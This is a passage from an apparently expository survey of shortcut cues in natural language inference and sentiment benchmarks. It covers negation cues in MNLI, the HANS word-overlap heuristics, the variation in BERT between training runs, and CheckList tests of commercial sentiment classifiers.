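Progress on BERT since 2019 has been slight, even for methods that use group labels. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compare a model's average internal representations of items with and without the cue, and penalise the classifier for relying on the difference. Their method reached 76.8% accuracy on MNLI's worst group, compared with 76.0% for group DRO and 66.8% for standard training. The 0.8-point gap between their method and group DRO is about the size of the variation between training runs. They used group labels on MNLI, and also tried the method with inferred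 groups, but on images of coloured digits.

### Do prompted language models use the same cues?

Prompted language models do not learn the cues by fine-tuning on MNLI, though their web training data may include the dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether these models, like fine-tuned ones, can do well on MNLI without the information a human reader would need. They used software to tag each word's part of speech and, in one version, deleted all the nouns from both the premise and the hypothesis. Other versions deleted the verbs, shuffled the words, removed the premise, or kept only nouns and verbs. Earlier studies had found that people struggle to label many examples altered in these ways.

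RoBERTa, fine-tuned on intact text, fell from 87.8% to 72.8% when the nouns disappeared. To compare models with different starting points, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate how much of a model's advantage over chance survives:

R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − chance) / (accuracy on clean text − chance)

Chance accuracy is 33.3% with three labels, so RoBERTa's R is 39.5/54.5, or 72%. An R of 100% would mean no loss of accuracy, and 0% would mean that accuracy fell to chance.

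Raw accuracy can make the loss look too large, because damaged text pushes many language models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items. Some useful information may still have affected its scores for the three answers, but not enough to change which scored highest. Centred accuracy corrects for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all items from its score on the current item, then picking the highest result. The correction uses no gold labels, and it raised DeepSeek's R from 22% to 49%.

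The next table gives R without nouns. Its last two columns refer to new items, described below.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI, mean of three rounds | New items, MNLI style | New items, no cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
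| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |

Every model that answers directly keeps more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI, usually about twice as much or more. Size makes little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Label cues would explain the difference between the datasets, because ANLI's writers had to fool models that had already learned the usual cues. A hypothesis-only classifier gets 54% of MNLI's items right but only 42% to 43% of ANLI's.

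The contrast could also come from memorisation. MNLI has been on the web since 2017, and a model that has seen an item may recognise it even with words missing. To look for signs of this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid a word and had Qwen restore it, measured the probability that two of the models assigned to each item's rarest words, and searched the training text of OLMo's previous version for exact 13-word sequences. Qwen restored words from ANLI about as often as words from MNLI. The search found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round, most of which are Wikipedia text, but only 21% of MNLI's. If familiarity with the text helped, ANLI should have been more robust than MNLI.

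They then compared items whose premises the search had found with the remaining items. Of 80 such comparisons across models, datasets and kinds of damage, seven showed statistically significant differences, in both directions, and about four would be expected by chance. This is fairly good evidence against memorisation for the open models, although the search would have missed paraphrased copies. Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of GPT-4o or Grok.

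The evidence for cues is more direct, but at first it covered only some of the models. For OLMo 3 32B, the easy items lost 7.5 points less than the hard ones when the nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. The easy items lost more than the hard ones when only nouns and verbs remained, the one kind of damage that removes function words, including "not", "no" and "never". The smaller OLMo and Qwen behaved in the same way. In contrast, GPT-4o's easy items lost more than its hard ones without nouns, and Mistral and Grok showed no clear difference.

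Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built a better test from new items. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, and had two other language models write hypotheses for them. The models wrote some hypotheses using MNLI's instructions and examples, and others using instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the results without seeing the intended labels. After the researchers removed every disputed or flawed item, 368 remained: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 without the cues, and 52 pairs taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

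All eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others when the nouns were removed, even though no model could have memorised any of the items. When only nouns and verbs were left, the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. The differences between the styles range from 4 points for DeepSeek to 25 for Qwen. The agreement among the eight models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same few hundred items. The hypotheses without cues were also longer, but length does not easily explain the reversal.

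Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, is the exception in the comparison of MNLI with ANLI. Without nouns, it kept 43% of its performance on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Its score on clean MNLI was also low, at 71.8%. There are too few data to conclude that reasoning stops a model from relying on the cues but lowers its agreement with MNLI's annotators. Grok answered 400 MNLI items, so chance alone could move its 43% by about 12 points either way, and Mistral's difference between the two benchmarks is only 13 points. On the new items, Grok showed the same preference for MNLI's style as the other models.

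The models' use of cues when half the words are missing also does not show that they need them. On undamaged text, the eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the new items without cues, only 1 to 5 points below their scores on the MNLI-style items, so they can evidently draw the inferences. A high MNLI score alone does not show this, because cues can produce much of the same score.

### Hypotheses written by language models

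Researchers increasingly use language models instead of crowdworkers to write test and training data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions SNLI's crowdworkers received and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained hypothesis-only BERT classifiers on the generated hypotheses. These classifiers scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses for the same captions.

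The cues were stronger but only partly the same. Proebsting and Poliak list the words that indicate one label at least 80% of the time, ordered by frequency because a rare word helps a classifier little even if it predicts the label well. For contradictions in SNLI, the list includes "Nobody" and "No", which each indicate the label 93% of the time, along with "sleeping" and "cats". Mistral's list includes "not" and "no", but GPT-4's ten most common cue words for contradiction include no negation. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by placing people somewhere else. The word "swimming" appears in 16,281 of its hypotheses, 92% of which are contradictions. For a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, it wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool."

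Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample of GPT-4's hypotheses, slightly more than for SNLI. But the hypotheses are repetitive, because one model with one prompt repeats the same few ideas and lacks the varied habits of thousands of crowdworkers. Ten words were enough to classify more than 60% of each model-written set, while on SNLI ten words barely beat always guessing the most common label. GPT-4's habits still overlap somewhat with those of human writers, since a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, better than on SNLI itself.

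These were models from 2023, but newer ones can still reproduce the cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis generated their new items with GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. When the prompt included MNLI examples, 39% of the contradictions contained a negation word. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI labelled 65.5% of these items correctly, more than on MNLI itself. When the models were told to avoid the cues, the classifier's accuracy fell to 41.9%. Model-written data can therefore have weaker cues than MNLI, but only if the people generating it tell the models to avoid the cues and check the results.

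### Which correlations are spurious?

Papers on these gaps usually call the link between negation and contradiction a spurious correlation. Gardner and colleagues proposed a strict definition of this term in *Competency Problems* (2021). They argued that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label by itself, because a word's effect always depends on the words around it. By this standard, every correlation between one word and a label is spurious, including the one between "excellent" and positive reviews.

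Eisenstein disagreed in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), distinguishing whether a word predicts the label from whether changing the word would change the label. Using a small artificial grammar, Eisenstein showed that either can be true without the other. Almost every word in real data correlates with some label at least slightly, so deciding which correlations are harmful takes knowledge of the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) added the practical objection that a dataset with no such correlations might also lose useful information about the world, and that stronger models would find subtler patterns anyway.

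Negation is a complicated case for both sides. Putting "never" into a true hypothesis will often make it false, so negation is relevant to the label, unlike the "so" planted in BiasedSST. People presumably also use more negation when they contradict each other, though perhaps not in MNLI's proportions. It may therefore be reasonable for a model to treat "never" as mild evidence of contradiction. The model is at fault when that evidence outweighs a premise that determines the label, and BERT's 65.7% accuracy on the worst group is evidence of this fault under either definition.

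In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) built a Hebrew inference benchmark by converting existing Hebrew datasets, and used rules to turn true hypotheses into false ones. They dropped six of the rules, including the one that negates a verb, because a hypothesis-only classifier could detect the hypotheses those rules produced. A fine-tuned hypothesis-only classifier then scored 42% on their benchmark, compared with 58% on a Hebrew translation of MNLI. The cues are weaker, but the benchmark now has fewer examples of verb negation, one of the most common ways to contradict someone, so a model that misreads negated verbs could still do well on it.

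## Word overlap and sentence structure in entailment

A cue such as "never" is in the hypothesis alone. Other shortcuts depend on how closely the two texts resemble each other. A true hypothesis often repeats part of the premise, so a model can do well by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models trained on MNLI do this. It tests three heuristics, or rules of thumb:

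| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that… | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
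| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, since a grammatical unit of the premise is a series of consecutive words, and any such series uses only words from the premise.

### Why MNLI rarely penalises the heuristics

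McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training items to which each heuristic applies. The count for a broader heuristic includes the items counted for the narrower ones.

| Heuristic | Items where it is right | Items where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

These items make up 0.6% of the 392,702 in the training set. A model that always followed the lexical overlap heuristic would get 261 of them wrong, which would lower its training accuracy by 0.07 percentage points.

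Even those 261 items are weak evidence against the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn that a dropped negation means contradiction and keep the heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 items, such as the pair "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". McCoy and colleagues suspect that any dataset written this way would have the same gap. Workers who need a false or uncertain sentence probably find it easier to bring in new words than to rearrange the old ones.

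### How BERT did on HANS

HANS has ten sentence templates for each of its three heuristics, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it fails. A program filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, for 30,000 items in total. Any person in the vocabulary could plausibly do any of the actions, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd. Where a template depends on a verb's grammar, the verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction needed. The items for a broad heuristic leave out cases that a narrower one would cover.

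HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because "neutral" and "contradiction" can be hard to tell apart in its examples. Suppose the premise is "The judge helped the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge". The actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests "neutral", but a reader could take the premise to imply that the actor did not help, which suggests "contradiction". McCoy and colleagues had models predict one of MNLI's three labels and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. Merging those two labels before training gave similar results.

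They tested BERT and three older models. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN uses a grammatical analysis of each sentence. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the mean of the six HANS scores.

| Model | MNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | HANS mean |
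|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

BERT was right on about 97% of the entailment items and 12% of the others, and most of its errors were predictable. Its mean is (95 + 99 + 98 + 16 + 4 + 16)/6, or 54.7%. Guessing would score 50%, so someone who saw only the mean might conclude that BERT was nearly guessing.

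The non-entailment scores are averages too. BERT got half of the items right when the hypothesis was a clause that followed a word like "if" or "unless", but none when the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object.

People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Ninety-five crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded another 105 who failed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. Some of the subsequence items resemble sentences that people misread in psychological experiments, such as "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment items (77%), so they were not simply following the heuristics.

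HANS alone can't show that word overlap causes BERT's errors. Every hypothesis in it repeats the premise's words, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, unfamiliar sentence would get the same scores. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) offer more direct evidence in *UNMASK*. They had a language model propose surface patterns that might predict MNLI's labels, and kept those that did. GPT-4o then edited items to remove a pattern without changing how the hypothesis related to the premise, and a second language model checked the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell after the edit, they concluded that the classifier relied on the pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six, and the patterns included word overlap and negation. No person checked the edits as part of the procedure, so some may also have changed the meaning.

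### Missing data or missing ability

A model could fail on HANS because it can't represent who did what to whom, or because nothing in its training data required it to use that information. To separate these explanations, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items made from HANS's templates to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%, and retrained all four models. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and ESIM scored 99% on one part and 100% on the other five. BERT's MNLI score hardly changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

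DA reached only 26% on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap, and its MNLI score fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. It ignores word order, so no amount of training data could teach it to distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors." BERT and ESIM failed mainly because they lacked relevant training data.

A perfect score could also mean that BERT had memorised 30 templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, each leaving six of the templates out of the added data and testing the model on those six. Some of BERT's results were:

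| Template left out of training | Correct label | BERT trained on MNLI only (%) | BERT with the other templates added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors" → "The artists saw the authors" | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned" → "The managers heard the secretary" | Non-entailment | 2 | 10 |
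| Passive premise, roles reversed in the hypothesis | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Passive premise, roles kept in the hypothesis | Entailment | 100 | 0 |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" → "The banker ran" | Entailment | 100 | 3 |

BERT averaged 56% across the 15 non-entailment templates when tested on templates left out of its training, up from 12% when trained on MNLI alone. Its average on the 15 entailment templates fell from 98% to 73%. Much of the gain therefore transferred to new constructions, but BERT also began to predict non-entailment too often.

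For example, the two passive templates have different correct labels, but when the training data included only one of them, BERT gave that template's label to both. It had replaced its rule about word overlap with an equally wrong rule about passives.

The swapped sentences are the best evidence that BERT already had the ability, because its accuracy on them rose from 0% to 100% without training on any examples of that template. Other researchers had also found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects.

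The added data also helped with a different construction, in which the premise compares two things, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", and the hypothesis swaps them. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

### Differences between training runs

BERT's 16% score on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap came from one training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training items.

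| Test | Lowest run (%) | Mean (%) | Highest run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS non-entailment, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS non-entailment, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS non-entailment, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| Swapped subject and object only | 0 | 19 | 66 |

The runs' MNLI scores differed by little more than a point. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the items, and all 100 runs got the same 526 of the 9,815 items wrong. But the MNLI scores did not reveal a large difference on swapped sentences, where one run got every item wrong and another got two-thirds of them right.

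This is likely because MNLI contains so few items on which the heuristic fails. A model that ignores subjects and objects does about as well in training as one that tracks them, so small chance differences determine which one emerges. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 runs, one that used grammar with some success and one that treated sentences almost as unordered collections of words. It cites a 2022 finding that the two groups lie in separate low-loss regions of parameter space.

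This variation makes single runs poor evidence for comparing models or remedies. On the non-entailment items for lexical overlap, accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, so the difference between two random runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or 17 points. A researcher who trains an ordinary model and a modified one, once each, could therefore see a 15-point gain on these items by chance. Accuracy on the subsequence items varies far less, and even the best of the 100 runs got only 14% of them right, so an unlucky run doesn't explain that failure.

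### Changing a single word

Two sentences can also share nearly all their words and still contradict each other because one word differs. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word or short phrase in each. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", a contradiction if both sentences describe the same scene. Every replacement word also appears in SNLI's training set, so no model failed because a word was new to it.

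Three crowdworkers checked each pair, and 8,193 pairs remained. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1% on this set, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test. The models, all trained on SNLI, did much worse on the new pairs:

| Model | SNLI test (%) | New pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DA | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 |
| KIM (ESIM with word relations from a dictionary) | 88.6 | 83.5 |

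The new set is 87% contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would beat every model in the table. Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend using the set only alongside the original test. But the imbalance also makes the errors informative. ESIM correctly labeled 99.7% of the synonym pairs, where high overlap goes with entailment, but only 70.4% of the main group of pairs with opposites, such as "loves" and "dislikes". A lookup in WordNet, a database of relations between words, got only 70.5% of the synonym pairs right, so ESIM's near-perfect score on them probably comes more from overlap than from knowledge of synonyms.

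ESIM's accuracy on contradictions rose with the number of training contradictions that had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis. It was 40.2% with no such examples, 70.6% with one to four, and 98.5% with 100 or more. The model scored 96% on colours, which are common in photo captions, and 3% on planets, which are not. These models could evidently learn that two words exclude each other, but they needed examples of each pair. KIM, which gets such relations from WordNet, was less affected, and its accuracy fell by only five points.

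In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first examined a sample of 100 errors that the Residual-Stacked-Encoder made on MNLI. They attributed 29 to word overlap, where the model answered "entailment" because unrelated sentences shared many words, or "neutral" because a true hypothesis shared few with its premise. Another 13 involved negation, and 26 had no obvious cause. They then generated large tests for the main types of error and ran them on six models that predate BERT.

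| Test | How they made it | Accuracy of the six models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | Original items | 63.5–74.2 |
| Antonyms | Copy a sentence and replace one word with its opposite | 6.3–36.4 |
| Numerical reasoning | Change quantities in sentences from algebra problems | 21.2–31.3 |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2–58.3 |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5–52.4 |
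| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" to the premise five times | 48.0–63.7 |
| Spelling | Misspell a word in the hypothesis | 51.1–68.3 |

Five of the six models scored 15% or less on the matched antonym test, below the 33% expected from guessing. This fits the overlap heuristic, because the correct answer is always "contradiction" and the two sentences share all but one word. At least two of three annotators accepted the label "contradiction" for 86% of a sample, so labeling errors can't explain scores this low.

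The word overlap test is harder to interpret. It adds "true is true" to the hypothesis, which cannot change the correct label, and people still agreed with the label 91% of the time. Accuracy fell by 10 to 27 points, which Naik and colleagues attribute to the lower overlap. But adding the same phrase to the premise instead lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points, so much of the drop may come from the strangeness of the text. The comparison with the negation test is easier to interpret, because the two phrases are almost equally strange. Accuracy was 3 to 10 points lower with "false is not true" than with "true is true".

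Naik and colleagues designed the stress tests around the errors of the Residual-Stacked-Encoder, which had the best MNLI score of the six models and the worst score on four of the six tests. Its low stress-test scores are therefore not evidence that models with better MNLI scores are more fragile.

### HANS scores in 2025 and 2026

BERT's performance on HANS has not improved with newer software. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT on MNLI in ten separate runs. It averaged 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the items. Since half of the HANS items are entailment, these figures imply about 97% accuracy on those items and 7% on the rest. Min and colleagues note that training for more than ten passes through the data, instead of the usual three, significantly improves the HANS score.

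Larger models do better, but the imbalance can persist. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models on a small part of MNLI. Each model had dozens of times as many parameters as BERT.

| Model | MNLI, matched (%) | HANS overall (%) | HANS entailment (%) | HANS non-entailment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
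| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 92.0 | 69.6 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with rules | 91.5 | 73.1 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 92.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with rules | 92.9 | 74.7 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

The rows "with rules" refer to a method that pairs training items with written advice. It rewards the model for predicting the correct label after good advice about the task and penalises it for doing so after misleading advice. The method improved scores on non-entailment items by five to eight points, but the models still got about half of them wrong.

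Min and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned on MNLI for the experiment, to answer yes or no to whether the hypothesis followed. It scored 82% on HANS, with or without five examples in the prompt. They do not report accuracy by label, but half the items are in each class, so even if GPT-4o got every entailment item right, it must have been right on at least 64% of the non-entailment items. That is well above the two fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on MNLI may teach the heuristic to models that would otherwise avoid it, but GPT-4o is also a stronger model, so only a test of the same model with and without fine-tuning could show whether fine-tuning explains the difference.

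An overall HANS score can also rise without the model getting better at inference. When Min and colleagues added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 87%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, and the model answered "no" more often. This helps on HANS because many of its misleading pairs differ only slightly. On MNLI, the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 75%.

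Low scores from prompting also need careful interpretation. Madaan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. These models did poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt, but even one example helped considerably, so part of the failure came from the task being unclear. Memorisation is a smaller worry for HANS than for older benchmarks. Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS items in the training text of two models they trained from scratch.

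The scores of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 show that the heuristics persisted in models after BERT. But all three models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

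## Phrasings that sentiment classifiers misread

A sentiment classifier can get most reviews right by weighing favourable words against unfavourable ones, much as an inference model can do well on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences share words. This shortcut fails when the rest of a sentence changes how those favourable or unfavourable words affect its sentiment. Most of the examples below come from Ribeiro et al. and Barnes et al.

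| Phrasing | Example | What a count of good and bad words misses |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The food is not poor. | "Not" reverses "poor" |
| Negation of a whole clause | I don't think it is a particularly interesting film. | The negation comes six words before "interesting" |
| "But" clause | The plot was nice, but a little slow. | The sentence contains two opinions, and a reader must decide which matters more |
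| Change over time | I used to hate this airline, although now I like it. | Only the present opinion counts |
| Reported opinion | Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional. | The hatred is other people's |
| Sarcasm | I love it when people yell at me first thing in the morning. | The writer means the opposite |
| Idiom | I'm pulling my hair out. | No single word is negative |
| Comparison | It was better than the first hotel. | Swapping the two hotels would reverse the opinion |

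Negation is hard for sentiment classifiers because it often doesn't change the sentiment. The part of a sentence that a negation reverses is called its scope. In "We didn't rent a car, and the hotel was lovely", the word "lovely" is outside the scope of "didn't", so a classifier should ignore the negation. It should not ignore the negation in "The hotel wasn't lovely", where "lovely" is within the scope of "wasn't".

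### CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed their method, CheckList, from software engineering, where testers often check how a program responds to chosen inputs without looking at its code. The tester lists capabilities a model should have, such as knowing common words and handling negation and typos, and tests each one in up to three ways.

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels, all aimed at one behaviour.
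- An invariance test changes a text in a way that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions, so they work on unlabelled text. Ribeiro and colleagues used tweets to airlines, and counted an invariance failure only if the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

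Most of the simple sentences come from templates, as in HANS. One template is "I (negation) (positive verb) the (thing)". Each gap has a list of words, and the program generates every combination. Two negations, two verbs and three things give 12 sentences, such as "I didn't love the food." To lengthen the lists, a tester can hide a word and have RoBERTa predict replacements. For "I really ... the flight", it predicts "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative.

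The team tested three commercial services (Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend) in November 2019 and got similar results when they repeated the tests in April 2020. They also tested the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SST-2, where they score 92.7% and 94.8% respectively. The table gives failure rates in percent.

| Example from the test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
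|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That cabin crew is extraordinary. | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| The food is not poor. | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| I used to hate this airline, although now I like it. | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
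| Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional. | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Do I think that is an awkward customer service? Yes. | 9.0 | 57.6 | 20.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No. | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| The company is Australian. | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| This aircraft is not private. | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

BERT and RoBERTa almost never misclassify a plain positive or negative adjective, so vocabulary can't explain their other failures. The two question tests isolate the problem best because their sentences have the same form except for the final word, "yes" or "no". A system that used only the question and ignored the answer would pass every "yes" item and fail every "no" item. Microsoft's service comes close to this pattern, and BERT and RoBERTa fail more than half of the "no" items.

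RoBERTa's results also show that a low failure rate on one template is weak evidence that a model handles negation. It fails only 7.2% of the sentences ending in "wasn't", but 30% of the sentences with a phrase about Tuesday in the middle and 55% of the "no" answers.

The models' difficulty with negation does not show up in SST-2's own sentences. About 18% of the development set, or roughly 157 sentences, contains some form of negation. BERT classifies 91.5% of these correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%, each about a point below its overall score. The margin of error for a sample this size is about four points, so these figures are consistent with no gap.

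The systems also failed invariance tests on ordinary tweets. Changing a place name altered 6% to 21% of predictions, depending on the system, and adding a random web address or username altered 7% to 25%. Adding a plainly negative phrase to a tweet made Google's score noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time.

These numbers are not error rates for real text. Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates, and the sentences within each test are nearly identical. BERT's 84.8% failure rate is therefore close to a single observation about one sentence pattern, however many sentences the program generates. The test sentences were also about airlines, whereas BERT had learned sentiment from film reviews, though it had no trouble with simple opinions about cabin crews.

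CheckList also exposed faults that its inventors had not looked for. In a five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's service devised about 30 tests and ran about 20 of them. The service already had its own negation benchmark and had drawn customer complaints for years, but the team still found many new bugs. Their tests included hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied negations such as "I wish it was good". In a separate experiment on duplicate-question detection, people who had the list of capabilities found an average of 5.5 significant bugs in two hours, compared with 2.2 for people without it.

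### Neutral sentences and a model with no neutral class

BERT and RoBERTa do worst on sentences that express no opinion. BERT misclassifies 94.6% of sentences like "The company is Australian." But SST-2 leaves out neutral sentences, so models trained on it can only divide their probability between positive and negative. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds.

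Training on SST-2 does not teach a model to use that middle band, because it rewards probabilities near zero or one. The limits of the band are also a choice, and a wider band could only lower the failure rate. The three commercial services, which do have a neutral answer, fail on between 0% and 7.6% of the same sentences.

The 94.6% figure is therefore mainly the result of testing a two-class model on three classes, and is poor evidence that BERT misunderstands the sentence. It still matters to anyone planning to run such a model on tweets or news, because the model will label neutral text as positive or negative unless it is trained on different data.

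When a neutral sentence contains "not", Amazon's failure rate rises from 4.8% to 74.2% and Microsoft's from 0% to 40.4%. Both services classify neutral sentences well without negation, so the negation must be causing the additional errors. BERT's rate rises from 94.6% to 98.4%, but this is little evidence about the effect of negation because BERT already failed on nearly all neutral sentences without it.

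The objection doesn't apply to BERT's failures on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." That test accepts either "positive" or "neutral", so the neutral band can only reduce the number of failures.

Adding a neutral class from existing data would only partly solve the problem. In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) had five crowdworkers relabel each sentence in the development set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with separate options for "no sentiment" and "mixed sentiment". Of the 229 sentences labeled neutral in the treebank, only 44 were labeled "no sentiment" by a majority of workers. Majorities labeled 64 positive, 57 negative and 39 mixed, and the other 25 had no majority label. More than 80% of the treebank's positive and negative sentences kept their labels.

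Treebank readers probably used the middle of the slider when they were unsure. When Potts and colleagues trained RoBERTa on three classes from several review datasets, its F1 score on the treebank's test sentences was 89 for positive, 84 for negative and 44 for neutral. (F1 combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with how often its predictions of that class are right.) The neutral score is lower partly because the category has no clear meaning.

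### The sentences that four classifiers all missed

CheckList starts from phrasings that a tester suspects will cause trouble, whereas Barnes and colleagues collected errors on existing test sets and then looked for what they had in common. They used six datasets: the treebank, news articles, hotel reviews, product reviews, tweets and other short social media posts. They trained four classifiers on each: BERT, two older neural networks, and a simple model that ignores word order. They kept the test sentences that all four got wrong and removed those with incorrect labels. That left 836 sentences, 11.7% of the original test data, including 361 from the treebank.

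The team annotated the errors for linguistic features, and a sentence could have several. The counts below appear to include some sentences that the team later dropped because their labels were wrong.

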